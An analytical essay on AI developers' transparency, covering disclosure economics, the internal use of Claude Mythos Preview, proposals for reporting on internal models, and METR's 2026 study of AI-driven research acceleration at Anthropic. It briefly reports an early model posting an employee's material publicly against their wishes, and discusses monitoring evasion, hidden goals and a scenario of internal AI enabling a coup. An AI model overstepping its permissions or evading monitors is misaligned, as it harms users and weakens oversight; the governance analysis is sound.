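Twelve of the 13 companies published test results when they released their models, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts that others would need to repeat the tests. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. If a model's training data included the answers, its score overstates what it can do, which makes test scores an even poorer guide to job losses.

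*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) argues that companies should decide what to publish by considering who will read it and which decisions it might inform. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that has published its own disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope advises it.) The paper's example is Anthropic's reports on how criminals and governments misuse its models, which security teams elsewhere can use to stop similar attacks. The index does not distinguish between disclosures in this way. An indicator that includes the name of the program a company uses to collect training data from the web counts as much as the indicator for how many people use the model.

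### The theory of voluntary disclosure

For 27 indicators, Anthropic answered that the information was "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages" and intellectual property. Amazon acknowledged that it did not disclose the information for 33 indicators, and Google did the same for 30. Google sometimes gave specific reasons. It said that details of the training data could help attackers plant harmful material in the data, that compute figures could help rivals work out its methods, and that some effects of its models were difficult to measure.

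Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that under certain conditions almost every company will disclose the quality of its product, even if the quality is poor. Economists call this well-known result unravelling. It happens because buyers treat silence as bad news, so a company does worse by staying silent than by telling the truth.

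Suppose that companies sell products whose quality ranges from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. Each company knows its product's quality and can prove it or stay silent, but cannot lie. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If every company stays silent, buyers pay 50. A company whose product has a quality of 80 could get 80 by proving it, and every other company above 50 would also gain by disclosing.

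Once those companies have disclosed, buyers know that any silent company is somewhere between 0 and 50, so they pay it only 25. Every company above 25 then gains by disclosing, and the price paid to the remaining silent companies drops to 12.5. The process continues until only a company with a quality of 0 has no reason to disclose.

Robert Verrecchia added a proprietary cost in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). In the example, let disclosure cost every company the same amount, c, because rivals learn from it. A company of quality q then receives q − c if it discloses. Let t be the threshold, the quality at which a company gains equally from speaking and from silence. Companies below t stay silent, and because their qualities are spread evenly from 0 to t, buyers pay them t/2. At the threshold the two payoffs are equal:

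t − c = t/2, so t = 2c.

If c is 20, the threshold is 40. A company with a quality of 70 receives 70 − 20 = 50 by disclosing, which is better than the 20 that buyers pay a silent company. A company with a quality of 30 would have only 10 left after disclosing, so it stays silent and takes the 20. Every company below 40 makes the same choice, and buyers cannot tell a quality of 5 from a quality of 35. If c is 50 or more, the threshold reaches 100 and nobody discloses. (The factor of two comes from the assumption that all qualities are equally likely; with a different spread the threshold would be somewhere else.)

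Verrecchia's model explains several patterns in the index. Almost every company publishes test results, which attract customers and reveal little about how it built its model. Details of training data and compute reveal more and can also lead to lawsuits. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. The four companies that sell their models mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, against 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers need more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build products on it. In Verrecchia's model, these customers pay less for a product when its maker withholds information.

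The model could also explain why some companies became more secretive as AI grew from a research field into an industry. If the proprietary cost rises from 10 to 20, the threshold rises from 20 to 40, and companies between the old and new thresholds stop disclosing although their products are as good as before.

But competition cannot fully explain why companies withhold information. DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI all compete at or near the frontier, yet DeepSeek earned 44% of the points for compute and the other two earned none. Wan and colleagues found large differences between companies on nearly every subject, so they attribute most of the differences to the companies' own choices.

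### When silence hides strength

A frontier developer's silence is not a reliable sign that its AI model is weak. In Verrecchia's disclosure model, only weak companies stay silent, so an outsider can infer that a silent company is below the threshold. But this assumes that disclosure costs every company the same, and a developer with a stronger AI model may lose more by disclosing what it can do. News that an AI model can do the work of AI researchers would alert rivals, and might persuade a government to regulate the model or delay its release. A developer whose model couldn't do that work would have much less to fear from saying so.

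In a modified version of the example, disclosure is free for companies with a quality of up to 82 but costs those above 82 more than they could gain, so the strongest companies stay silent. Buyers cannot distinguish them from the weakest, so they pay every silent company a price equal to the silent group's average quality, which is 42. Companies between 42 and 82 disclose because doing so gets them a higher price. Those below 42 stay silent and benefit from being grouped with the strongest.

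Of the silent companies, 30% have a quality above 82, with an average of 91, and 70% have a quality below 42, with an average of 21. Buyers pay all of them 42. An official who assumed that silent companies were weak would be right about most of them, but would miss all the companies most likely to cause sudden job losses.

Some evidence suggests that the strongest developers are the most secretive. Wan and colleagues observed that developers disclosed the least about compute for the models thought to have used the most. This fits the idea that withholding information can hide a model's strength, but these developers are also large companies with valuable methods to protect and many potential lawsuits, so they might disclose just as little if their models were mediocre. They also don't hide every strength. OpenAI, for example, gave early notice of Astra's cyberattack abilities.

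Unravelling can also fail because readers are too trusting. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory experiment, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player knew a number and could reveal it or stay silent, and another had to guess it. When the first player stayed silent, the second was not suspicious enough and guessed too high, which made hiding low numbers profitable.

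A company may also be silent because it has nothing to disclose. Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that if outsiders cannot tell whether a company has the information, a company with bad news can stay silent and pass for an uninformed one, so unravelling stops even when disclosure is free. This applies well to employment because, as Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2024, developers generally do not know how people use a model inside a customer's product unless the customer tells them. A developer that publishes nothing about job losses may be hiding a study with alarming results, or may never have studied the question.

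The people who need data on usage and effects on jobs also have little influence over the developer. In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, buyers pay less when a seller withholds information. An insurer buying an AI model for claims work will ask whether it works, what it costs and whether it keeps data safe. A college that trains insurance clerks needs to know how many insurers have signed up, but neither the college nor the clerks are buying the model, so the developer loses no sales by withholding that number from them.

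A disclosure rule would prevent companies from staying silent, but the proprietary cost would remain, so they would have reason to answer as vaguely as the rule allowed. Confidential disclosure reduces the part of the cost that comes from rivals. In Verrecchia's version of the example, cutting the proprietary cost from 20 to 5 would lower the disclosure threshold from 40 to 10. Confidentiality would do little for a developer that fears regulation, since the government may be the reader it wants to avoid. A statistical agency that may publish only totals, and may not pass a company's answers to regulators, would partly address both concerns. With so few frontier developers, though, it would have to choose its totals carefully, because a total covering three or four companies can reveal a good deal about each of them.

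## Claude Mythos Preview: a model used inside its company before the public knew of it

A developer that discloses nothing may still have an unusually strong model, as Anthropic did for about a month in early 2026. On 24 February its employees began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which was far more capable than anything the company had trained before. A mistake revealed the model's existence to outsiders on 26 March. Anthropic announced it on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, but never put it on general sale. Ordinary customers got comparable abilities on 9 June, when the company released a newer model, Claude Fable 5.

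| Date in 2026 | Internal use so far | Event | What the public could know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | 0 weeks | Anthropic opens the model to its staff | Nothing |
| 16 March | 3 weeks | METR finishes examining internal models at four companies | Nothing yet |
| 26 March | 4 weeks | Fortune reports on leaked drafts | The model's name and some general claims about it |
| 7 April | 6 weeks | Anthropic announces the model and gives selected organisations access | Test scores, staff surveys and incidents, as Anthropic describes them |
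| 19 May | 12 weeks | METR publishes its findings | An outside view of internal AI use at the four companies, as of March |
| 9 June | 15 weeks | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | How well a model of this class does the customer's own work |

### What outsiders could have known

Anthropic suspected during training that Claude Mythos Preview would be powerful. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it kept the first usable version away from most staff for 24 hours while a small team checked whether the model might damage internal systems. The company had not done this with any earlier model. Employees then used the model widely for programming, research and producing training data.

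None of this was public. The best Anthropic model that outsiders could examine was Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than previous ones. Anyone who extrapolated from earlier releases would therefore have underestimated Mythos Preview.

A few outsiders knew of the model before the public did, because Anthropic gave it to some early customers and to outside testers, including METR, the research group Epoch AI and government organisations. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models. Mythos Preview was presumably one of them, since Anthropic's staff had it during the last three weeks of the study. Some officials may therefore have known in March what the model could do.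 But the tests Anthropic lists covered cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, not employment.

The leak came from a publicly searchable data store where Anthropic had left a draft announcement and nearly 3,000 other unpublished files. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that the company blamed human error and confirmed it was testing the model. In the draft, Anthropic wrote that the model had finished training and scored "dramatically higher" than Opus 4.6 in programming, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. A labour economist reading the draft would have learned that a model better at programming was coming, but not how much better it was or when it would be released.

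Another leaked file described a retreat at an English country house, where chief executives of European companies would try unreleased Claude capabilities and hear how businesses were adopting AI. It is unclear whether those capabilities included Mythos, but some large employers were going to see them before their workers could.

The system card of 7 April runs to more than 240 pages. It has chapters on weapons, cyberattacks and the model's possible welfare, but none on employment. The most useful part for a labour economist is the discussion of whether the model could automate AI research. Anthropic asked 18 people whether Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought so, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. The company suspected that follow-up questions would have lowered these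 numbers. People reported weaknesses that included managing vague, week-long tasks and checking its own work. In another survey, technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI.

These opinions come from inside the company that made the model. A labour ministry could still have used them, because many other firms employ software engineers and the answers distinguish speeding up a person's work from replacing the person.

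Independent measurement was becoming harder as models became able to do about two days of expert work. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that figures above 16 hours, or about two working days, are unreliable. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long, so METR gave no precise figure for Mythos Preview.

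In the terms of the insurance example, the internal lead was at least 15 weeks, and Anthropic's announcement gave the public nine weeks' notice. Requiring Anthropic to disclose the model on the first day of internal use would have added six weeks, which is little help to a government that needs 22 months to prepare. For job losses, the delay mattered less than the lack of information about work outside AI companies.

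A report on the first day would also have been less accurate. In the first weeks, people at Anthropic claimed several times that the model had made a major research contribution by itself. When the company followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or different in kind. The 24-hour review also missed the most worrying behaviour, which Anthropic discovered only by monitoring internal use. In one incident, an early version posted an employee's technical material on a public website against the employee's wishes. A disclosure rule would therefore need a follow-up report some weeks after the first.

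### Why Anthropic restricted the model

Anthropic's stated reason was cybersecurity. Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write programs to exploit them, with little human help. In an outside test, it became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, a task that would take an expert more than ten hours.

Defenders can use the same skill to find flaws first, so Anthropic gave selected organisations access for cybersecurity work only, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. It stated in the system card that its safety policy did not require it to restrict access.

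Cost was probably another reason for the limited release. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model Claude Mythos* quotes leaked drafts that describe the model as "very expensive for us to serve". Anthropic wanted to make it much more efficient before any general release. RDCO's *Anthropic’s New Model, The Mythos Wolf, Glasswing and Alignment* (2026), a summary of the technology analyst Ben Thompson's article, puts the price at five times that of Opus 4.6. Thompson saw several motives for limiting the release, including genuine concern about security.

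Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive counted, although the motives affect how long a restriction will last. A company can lift a restriction based on security once it has safeguards, and one based on cost once the model is cheaper to run. A company that restricts a model to keep an advantage over rivals may never have a reason to lift the restriction.

In this case the restriction on general use lasted nine weeks. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) described Fable 5 as the first widespread release from the new class of models. The system card for that release, from Anthropic (2026), explains that Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 are two configurations of one model. According to the website mythos.one, Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to a weaker model, while trusted partners get Mythos 5 with some of these safeguards removed. (US export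 controls interrupted access soon afterwards.)

### Gains that statistics miss

During those 15 weeks, Anthropic could use a Mythos-class model for any of its own work, while its Glasswing partners could use it only for cybersecurity. A developer in this position can automate part of its work without much of the change showing up in economic data.

Suppose an AI developer has 1,000 programmers and plans to hire 500 more, but a new internal model makes the extra hires unnecessary. Nobody loses a job, so the company files no layoff notice, and its headcount stays at 1,000. It has not sold the model, so it has no customers to survey and no revenue to report from it. Productivity figures show little because the extra work went into a future model that has not earned anything yet.

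The developer gains time. Anthropic estimated in April that making its staff four times as productive sped up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. If the pace of progress rises as u^e, where u is the productivity multiple and e is a constant, then 40^e = 2 and e is about 0.19. A fourfold productivity gain then speeds up progress by a factor of 4^0.19, or about 1.3.

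At that pace, 15 weeks of exclusive use would produce 19.5 weeks of normal progress, a gain of 4.5 weeks. This overstates the lead over rivals, because the survey compared Mythos Preview with no AI, and rivals had good models of their own. The calculation uses the company's own estimate, which it made before METR measured the pace at Anthropic later in the year.

### Apollo Research's scenario

The Apollo Research report that described the incentives for secrecy also contains a scenario in which such gains compound. A developer uses its best system to do AI research, and the better system that results takes over the research. The leader pulls further ahead with each round, offers outsiders less and less, and may use some systems internally without ever releasing them. Stix and colleagues write in their summary that the company could eventually have the analytical and strategic capabilities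 of a sovereign state but no democratic checks, and that a few people inside it could use those capabilities to stage a coup.

The report came out in April 2025, so Mythos Preview offers a partial test of its scenario. The start fits well. Anthropic first used its best model internally, including for research and for producing training data, and the public did not know about it for 30 days.

There is less evidence for the loop. Anthropic interviewed the people who had made the advances behind Mythos Preview and concluded that AI had not helped them significantly. The company acknowledged that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were commercially sensitive. Anthropic had also only just begun using Mythos Preview to develop its successors, so nobody could yet know how much it would speed up that work.

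The case fits poorly with the claim that the leading developer will withdraw from the market. Google, which competes with Anthropic at the frontier, was a launch partner, and Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale two months later. It did so just over a week after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public, and a company trying to attract investors has good reason to seek revenue. Anthropic's computing power is also limited, and chips running internal experiments cannot serve customers. In 2026 the company evidently expected to gain more from sales than from keeping the model for its own research.

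But if an internal model tripled the pace of progress, 15 weeks of exclusive use would bring 45 weeks of normal progress, and the 30 weeks gained might be worth more than a few months of sales. The scenario thus depends mainly on how much AI speeds up AI research, which outsiders can't observe without the developers' help.

Secrecy also ended sooner than the scenario assumes, and would have even without the leak, because Anthropic had already drafted its announcement. But apart from the leak, the company alone chose when to tell the public. There is also no sign that it used the model to enter other industries and undercut firms there, which is the part of the scenario that would put most people out of work.

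To prevent the scenario, Stix and colleagues recommend limits on who may use internal systems, two oversight bodies within each company and emergency plans drawn up with governments. They also want companies to test systems for hidden goals before using them internally.

### Reporting on internal models

Charnock and colleagues wrote the most detailed guide to what developers should report, a list of fifteen questions. For each of their four categories, they weigh the benefits of disclosure against the risks.

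| Category | Benefit | Risk | Proposed protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Outsiders see jumps in ability and the pace of progress | Rivals learn the developer's research strategy and may speed up | Publish summaries, or publish after a short delay |
| Usage | Outsiders can judge how much harm a failure might do | Rivals learn valuable methods, and weak supervision may attract criticism | Publish broad types of task and give evaluators the details |
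| Safety mitigations | Experts can find weaknesses before they cause harm | Attackers, or the model itself, may learn how to evade safeguards | Publish general descriptions and share the rest securely |
| Governance | Outsiders learn who may use the models and for what | Fear of bad publicity may stop a company from examining itself closely | Keep detailed reviews confidential |

For economic policy, the most important question about capabilities is what share of internal computing goes to internal models. A model can do more with more computing power per task, and a shift of chips and staff towards internal use suggests that the company is automating its research. Disclosing the share could also start a race, since rivals who saw it jump might raise their own. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing normalised figures, which show the trend but hide the level. For example, a developer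 could set last year's share at 100 and report this year's as 130.

One question under usage is what proportion of changes to the training system a human expert reviews. If the proportion fell from 90% to 40%, employees would be leaving more of the checking to AI, as well as the work itself. That would matter to labour economists because jobs that consist mostly of checking are often said to be safe from automation.

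On safety mitigations, Charnock and colleagues say that a developer can usually safely describe the training methods that shape a model's behaviour, but that an attacker could exploit details of its monitoring systems. On governance, they warn that a company might point to a rival's weaker rules to justify its own.

Besides the gap between internal and public models, their priorities are which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, how it would respond to them, what safety measures it has, and how much human review there is.

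The schedule proposed by Charnock and colleagues, which requires a report after any significant change in internal use and at least every 90 days, would not necessarily have revealed Mythos Preview sooner. If Anthropic had reported just before 24 February, the 90-day limit would have allowed it to wait until late May. Only the "significant change" condition would have required a report in February, and they leave its definition to future work. One option they discuss is to require an update when a change invalidates the developer's published argument that its internal use is safe. That would be too narrow for economic purposes, since a model could learn to do an accountant's job without becoming less safe.

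A reporting trigger from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, suits economic policy better. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues propose that a developer write a report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would have to argue that this use is safe. Under this proposal, a report on Mythos Preview would have been required in February.

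Maheshwari and colleagues designed a report format that would satisfy the rules on internal use in California, New York and the European Union, so a developer could write one report instead of three. The report can generally cover just the most capable or riskiest internal model. It would give indicators of risk for each way harm could begin, and the indicators about insiders who might misuse the model would go mainly to regulators. The intended readers are safety teams, regulators and auditors. A labour ministry would learn little from the report unless it also covered which tasks the model had taken over and whether the company had changed its hiring plans.

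Someone must also check that these reports are true. METR's study of the four companies shows that this is possible. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the study's findings relevant to work. AI agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when the results were easy to verify, but they did much worse at tasks requiring strategic judgement.

The companies could not veto the final report, but METR let them remove any non-public information about themselves. They could also withdraw without public notice until they had approved what METR could use. If a fifth company had joined and then dropped out, readers would not know. A developer with alarming results would have the most reason to leave. METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected how it designed the study and which redactions it challenged.

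### Giving rivals access to internal models

A more radical proposal, known as internal model transparency, would make a developer share the model itself. Once its own staff could use a model, the developer would have to offer it to researchers at rival companies, and possibly to trusted evaluators.

The aim is to weaken the incentive to automate AI research. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a model that saves it four months of research. If it keeps the model to itself, it gains four months on its rivals. If it must share the model, its rivals save the same four months without paying for development, so the developer might prefer to spend the money on something else. The regulator would only have to decide whether rivals can use the same models as the developer's own staff, not whether those models are safe.

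Developers would still have an incentive to build good programming models, because they also sell them. Sharing would help weaker companies catch up, which could speed up AI progress at first and leave governments less time to prepare for job losses. If only one country adopted the rule, its developers would give up part of their lead to foreign companies that kept their models private.

Security is a more immediate problem. On 24 February the rule would have sent Mythos Preview to several other companies before Anthropic knew how the early versions behaved. Many more people could then have used its cyberattack abilities, which is what Anthropic restricted the model to prevent. Limiting access to a few evaluators would reduce this danger but leave the developer's advantage over its rivals intact.

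A developer could also comply in name only by serving rivals a weaker version. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model but can respond differently to the same request because their safeguards differ. Even an identical model would do worse if outsiders got less computing power per task. To detect this, an evaluator would need access to both the version staff use and the version rivals receive, and would have to run the same tests on each.

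A developer could also get around the rule by charging so much that rivals could afford only a few experiments. Mythos Preview was already expensive, and outsiders could not tell how much of its price reflected the cost of running it. A regulator could cap the price at that cost plus a fixed margin, but the developer would then have to disclose how much computing power the model uses, one of the facts that developers most often keep secret.

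## METR's 2026 study of Anthropic: outside access, redacted evidence

How long governments have to prepare for job losses depends partly on how fast AI research is moving, and only the developers can measure that directly. In August 2026 Anthropic let METR look at its internal records to estimate the pace. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. But Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative.

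### What METR could see

METR's team, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff, spent 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse the data.

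METR's evaluators neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). This matters less for a study of pace than it might seem, because a few days with the newest model would not show how the whole series changed over time. One of the most useful records was the date on which each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which let METR place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the ones it sold. However, METR depended on Anthropic's own scores for the unreleased models.

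METR had worked with Anthropic on different terms earlier in the autumn. Before Claude Mythos 5.1 was released, METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment of how well the model could do AI research, and had ten business days to run a few of its own tests. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause disasters by pursuing their own aims. The reviewers saw only the internal version of the risk report.

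| Published in 2026 | What METR worked from | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September, on Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, ten business days with the model | Review and edit METR's draft, which METR then approved |
| 20 October, on misalignment | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto publication or redact any part; it redacted nothing |
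| 5 November, on the pace of research | Eleven weeks of internal data, about 15 interviews | Redact any non-public information; it removed most of the key evidence |

Anthropic had the strongest formal power over the October review but redacted nothing. A likely reason is that a short review of one document contained little that rivals could use. The study of pace contained a great deal that they could use, so the right to redact mattered much more there.

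METR alone decided on the methods and conclusions of its 2026 study of Anthropic. Anthropic could decline individual requests for data, although Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR also had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material, and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. This is an improvement on METR's spring study of four companies, from which a company could have withdrawn without readers finding out.

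METR disclosed several weaknesses in the process. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. Bot Mutiny notes that METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the subject. One METR team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

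### How fast the models are improving

METR estimated how Anthropic's pace in October 2026 compared with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade, such as fixing a program until it passes its tests.

| Evidence | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2; METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
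| Anthropic's benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index with models from all developers | 1.4 |

The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into one scale. If a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on such a scale, at 1.9 times that pace they would gain 19, or nearly two years of the old progress in one. At the ends of the confidence interval, they would gain 15 or 28.

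That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. A more basic problem is that points on a scale of ability have no natural size. If models first learn to do one-hour tasks and then two-hour tasks, the data can't establish whether the second step is as large as the first. The answer depends on how task difficulty is assumed to be distributed. METR tried several assumptions and got values from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

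Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, which would exaggerate its later gains. Or other developers may tune their models for benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make a figure that includes their models a poorer guide to Anthropic's progress. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also make the later pace look faster. Anthropic's models now score so well on many benchmarks that there is little room to measure further gains.

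Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the index estimate rose from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card to 1.9 once METR included unreleased models. The scores of these later internal models make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise went on as before. He points out that someone who looked only at public models could still make that argument. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher and well-informed outsider, had expected less, predicting a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

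Most of METR's team settled on a figure of about 2. They had evidence besides the index, but readers cannot see most of it. From the public evidence alone, a reader could reasonably believe that progress had sped up only slightly. AP (2026) wrote in its story summary that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", but left out the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

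METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. This percentage is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

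According to Bot Mutiny, METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon.

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure for their own work. In informal emoji polls on Slack, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In a different survey in April, technical staff had estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times faster, but because the surveys differed, the gain did not necessarily triple.

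A 12-fold gain in productivity would speed up the company's model improvement by less than 12 times, because experiments still have to wait for chips. Anthropic assumed in April that doubling the overall pace of progress takes about a 40-fold gain in productivity. On that assumption, a 12-fold gain would speed up progress by 12^0.19, or about 1.6 times, which is within METR's plausible range but below its central estimate.

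### What Anthropic reported, and the threshold of two

METR had already reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report in May. That part dealt with AI automating research and development, and covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the published evidence inadequate to establish it.

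Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR thought the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic relied substantially on other unpublished evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

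METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because people had been using Opus 4.6 since February and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated a key field of research. METR's own tests also supported the conclusion. The public has neither check for a model that the developer uses only internally, so the quality of the developer's own evidence matters more for such models.

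The next report, Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), appeared on 14 August. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) highlighted an internal model more capable than Mythos 5. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's products and systems. Anthropic also wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

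The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

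The wording mattered because of the company's own rules. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out its two conditions in the version that took effect in July:

- Anthropic observes, or expects, overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
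- The speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

A company that has observed a factor of 1.97 has not reached the threshold, so "not yet by a factor of 2" is accurate. But the first condition also covers what the company expects. If its models are still getting better at research, a company at 1.97 in July has good reason to expect 2 before long. A reader who saw only the public sentence could not tell whether Anthropic was at 1.97 or at 1.3, where it might expect to stay below the threshold for years.

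In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the main assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it "plausible" that Anthropic "had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence, concluded from the published findings that Anthropic had crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected rather than what it had observed.

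METR's estimate doesn't settle whether the threshold has been met, because it uses a different baseline. METR compared the current pace with the pace over a period of about 19 months, while the threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered much. If that rate was 10% higher than METR's baseline, a doubling in METR's terms would be only about 1.8 times the policy's baseline. A company has a good deal of room to interpret a threshold like this, and outsiders need the underlying figures to judge its interpretation.

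### From doubled progress to faster researchers

Cotra also estimated that AI would have to speed up Anthropic's researchers by a factor of four to nine, and perhaps ten by now, for overall progress to double. Each step of her calculation relies on an assumption.

She first assumes that a model's capability depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains that researchers find. Anthropic has called these gains "compute multipliers". Because the two are multiplied, their doublings add up. In an example with invented numbers, the multipliers used to double twice a year and training compute once, so effective compute doubled three times a year. For effective compute to grow twice as fast, it must double six times a year. Training compute still doubles only once, so the multipliers must double five times, which is 2.5 times as often as before.

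In general, if m is the old growth of the multipliers, c is the growth of training compute, and r is the factor by which the multipliers must speed up, then

r × m + c = 2(m + c), so r = 2 + c/m.

The value of r is 2.5 if training compute grew half as fast as the multipliers, and 3 if it grew equally fast. Cotra also gives a range of about 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because METR's estimate and AI's share of the speed-up are uncertain.

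The second assumption is that researchers need both time to think and write code and chips to test their ideas in order to find multipliers. Cotra uses a simple Cobb-Douglas model, a standard economic formula for combining two inputs, and gives labour and experiments roughly equal weight. The rate of discovery is then proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experimental compute. If experimental compute grows no faster than before, labour has to rise by a factor of r squared, which is 4 when r is 2 and 9 when r is 3.

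The result is very sensitive to METR's estimate and the weight given to labour. The table uses the formula for r, with training compute growing at 50% to 100% of the multipliers' growth rate.

| Overall pace | Required speed-up in multipliers | Labour speed-up if labour has half the weight | Labour speed-up if labour has a third of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45–1.6 | 2.1–2.6 | 3–4 |
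| 2 times | 2.5–3 | 6–9 | 16–27 |
| 3 times | 4–5 | 16–25 | 64–125 |

METR's plausible range for the overall pace is therefore consistent with researchers being sped up anywhere from twofold to more than a hundredfold. The table's figures also depend on AI having caused all of the acceleration. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, it alone raised the pace to 1.8 times, and with equal weights the labour speed-up would be about five- to sevenfold. In April, Anthropic assumed that doubling progress takes a 40-fold productivity gain, which in this model would imply a labour weight of only 25 to 30%.

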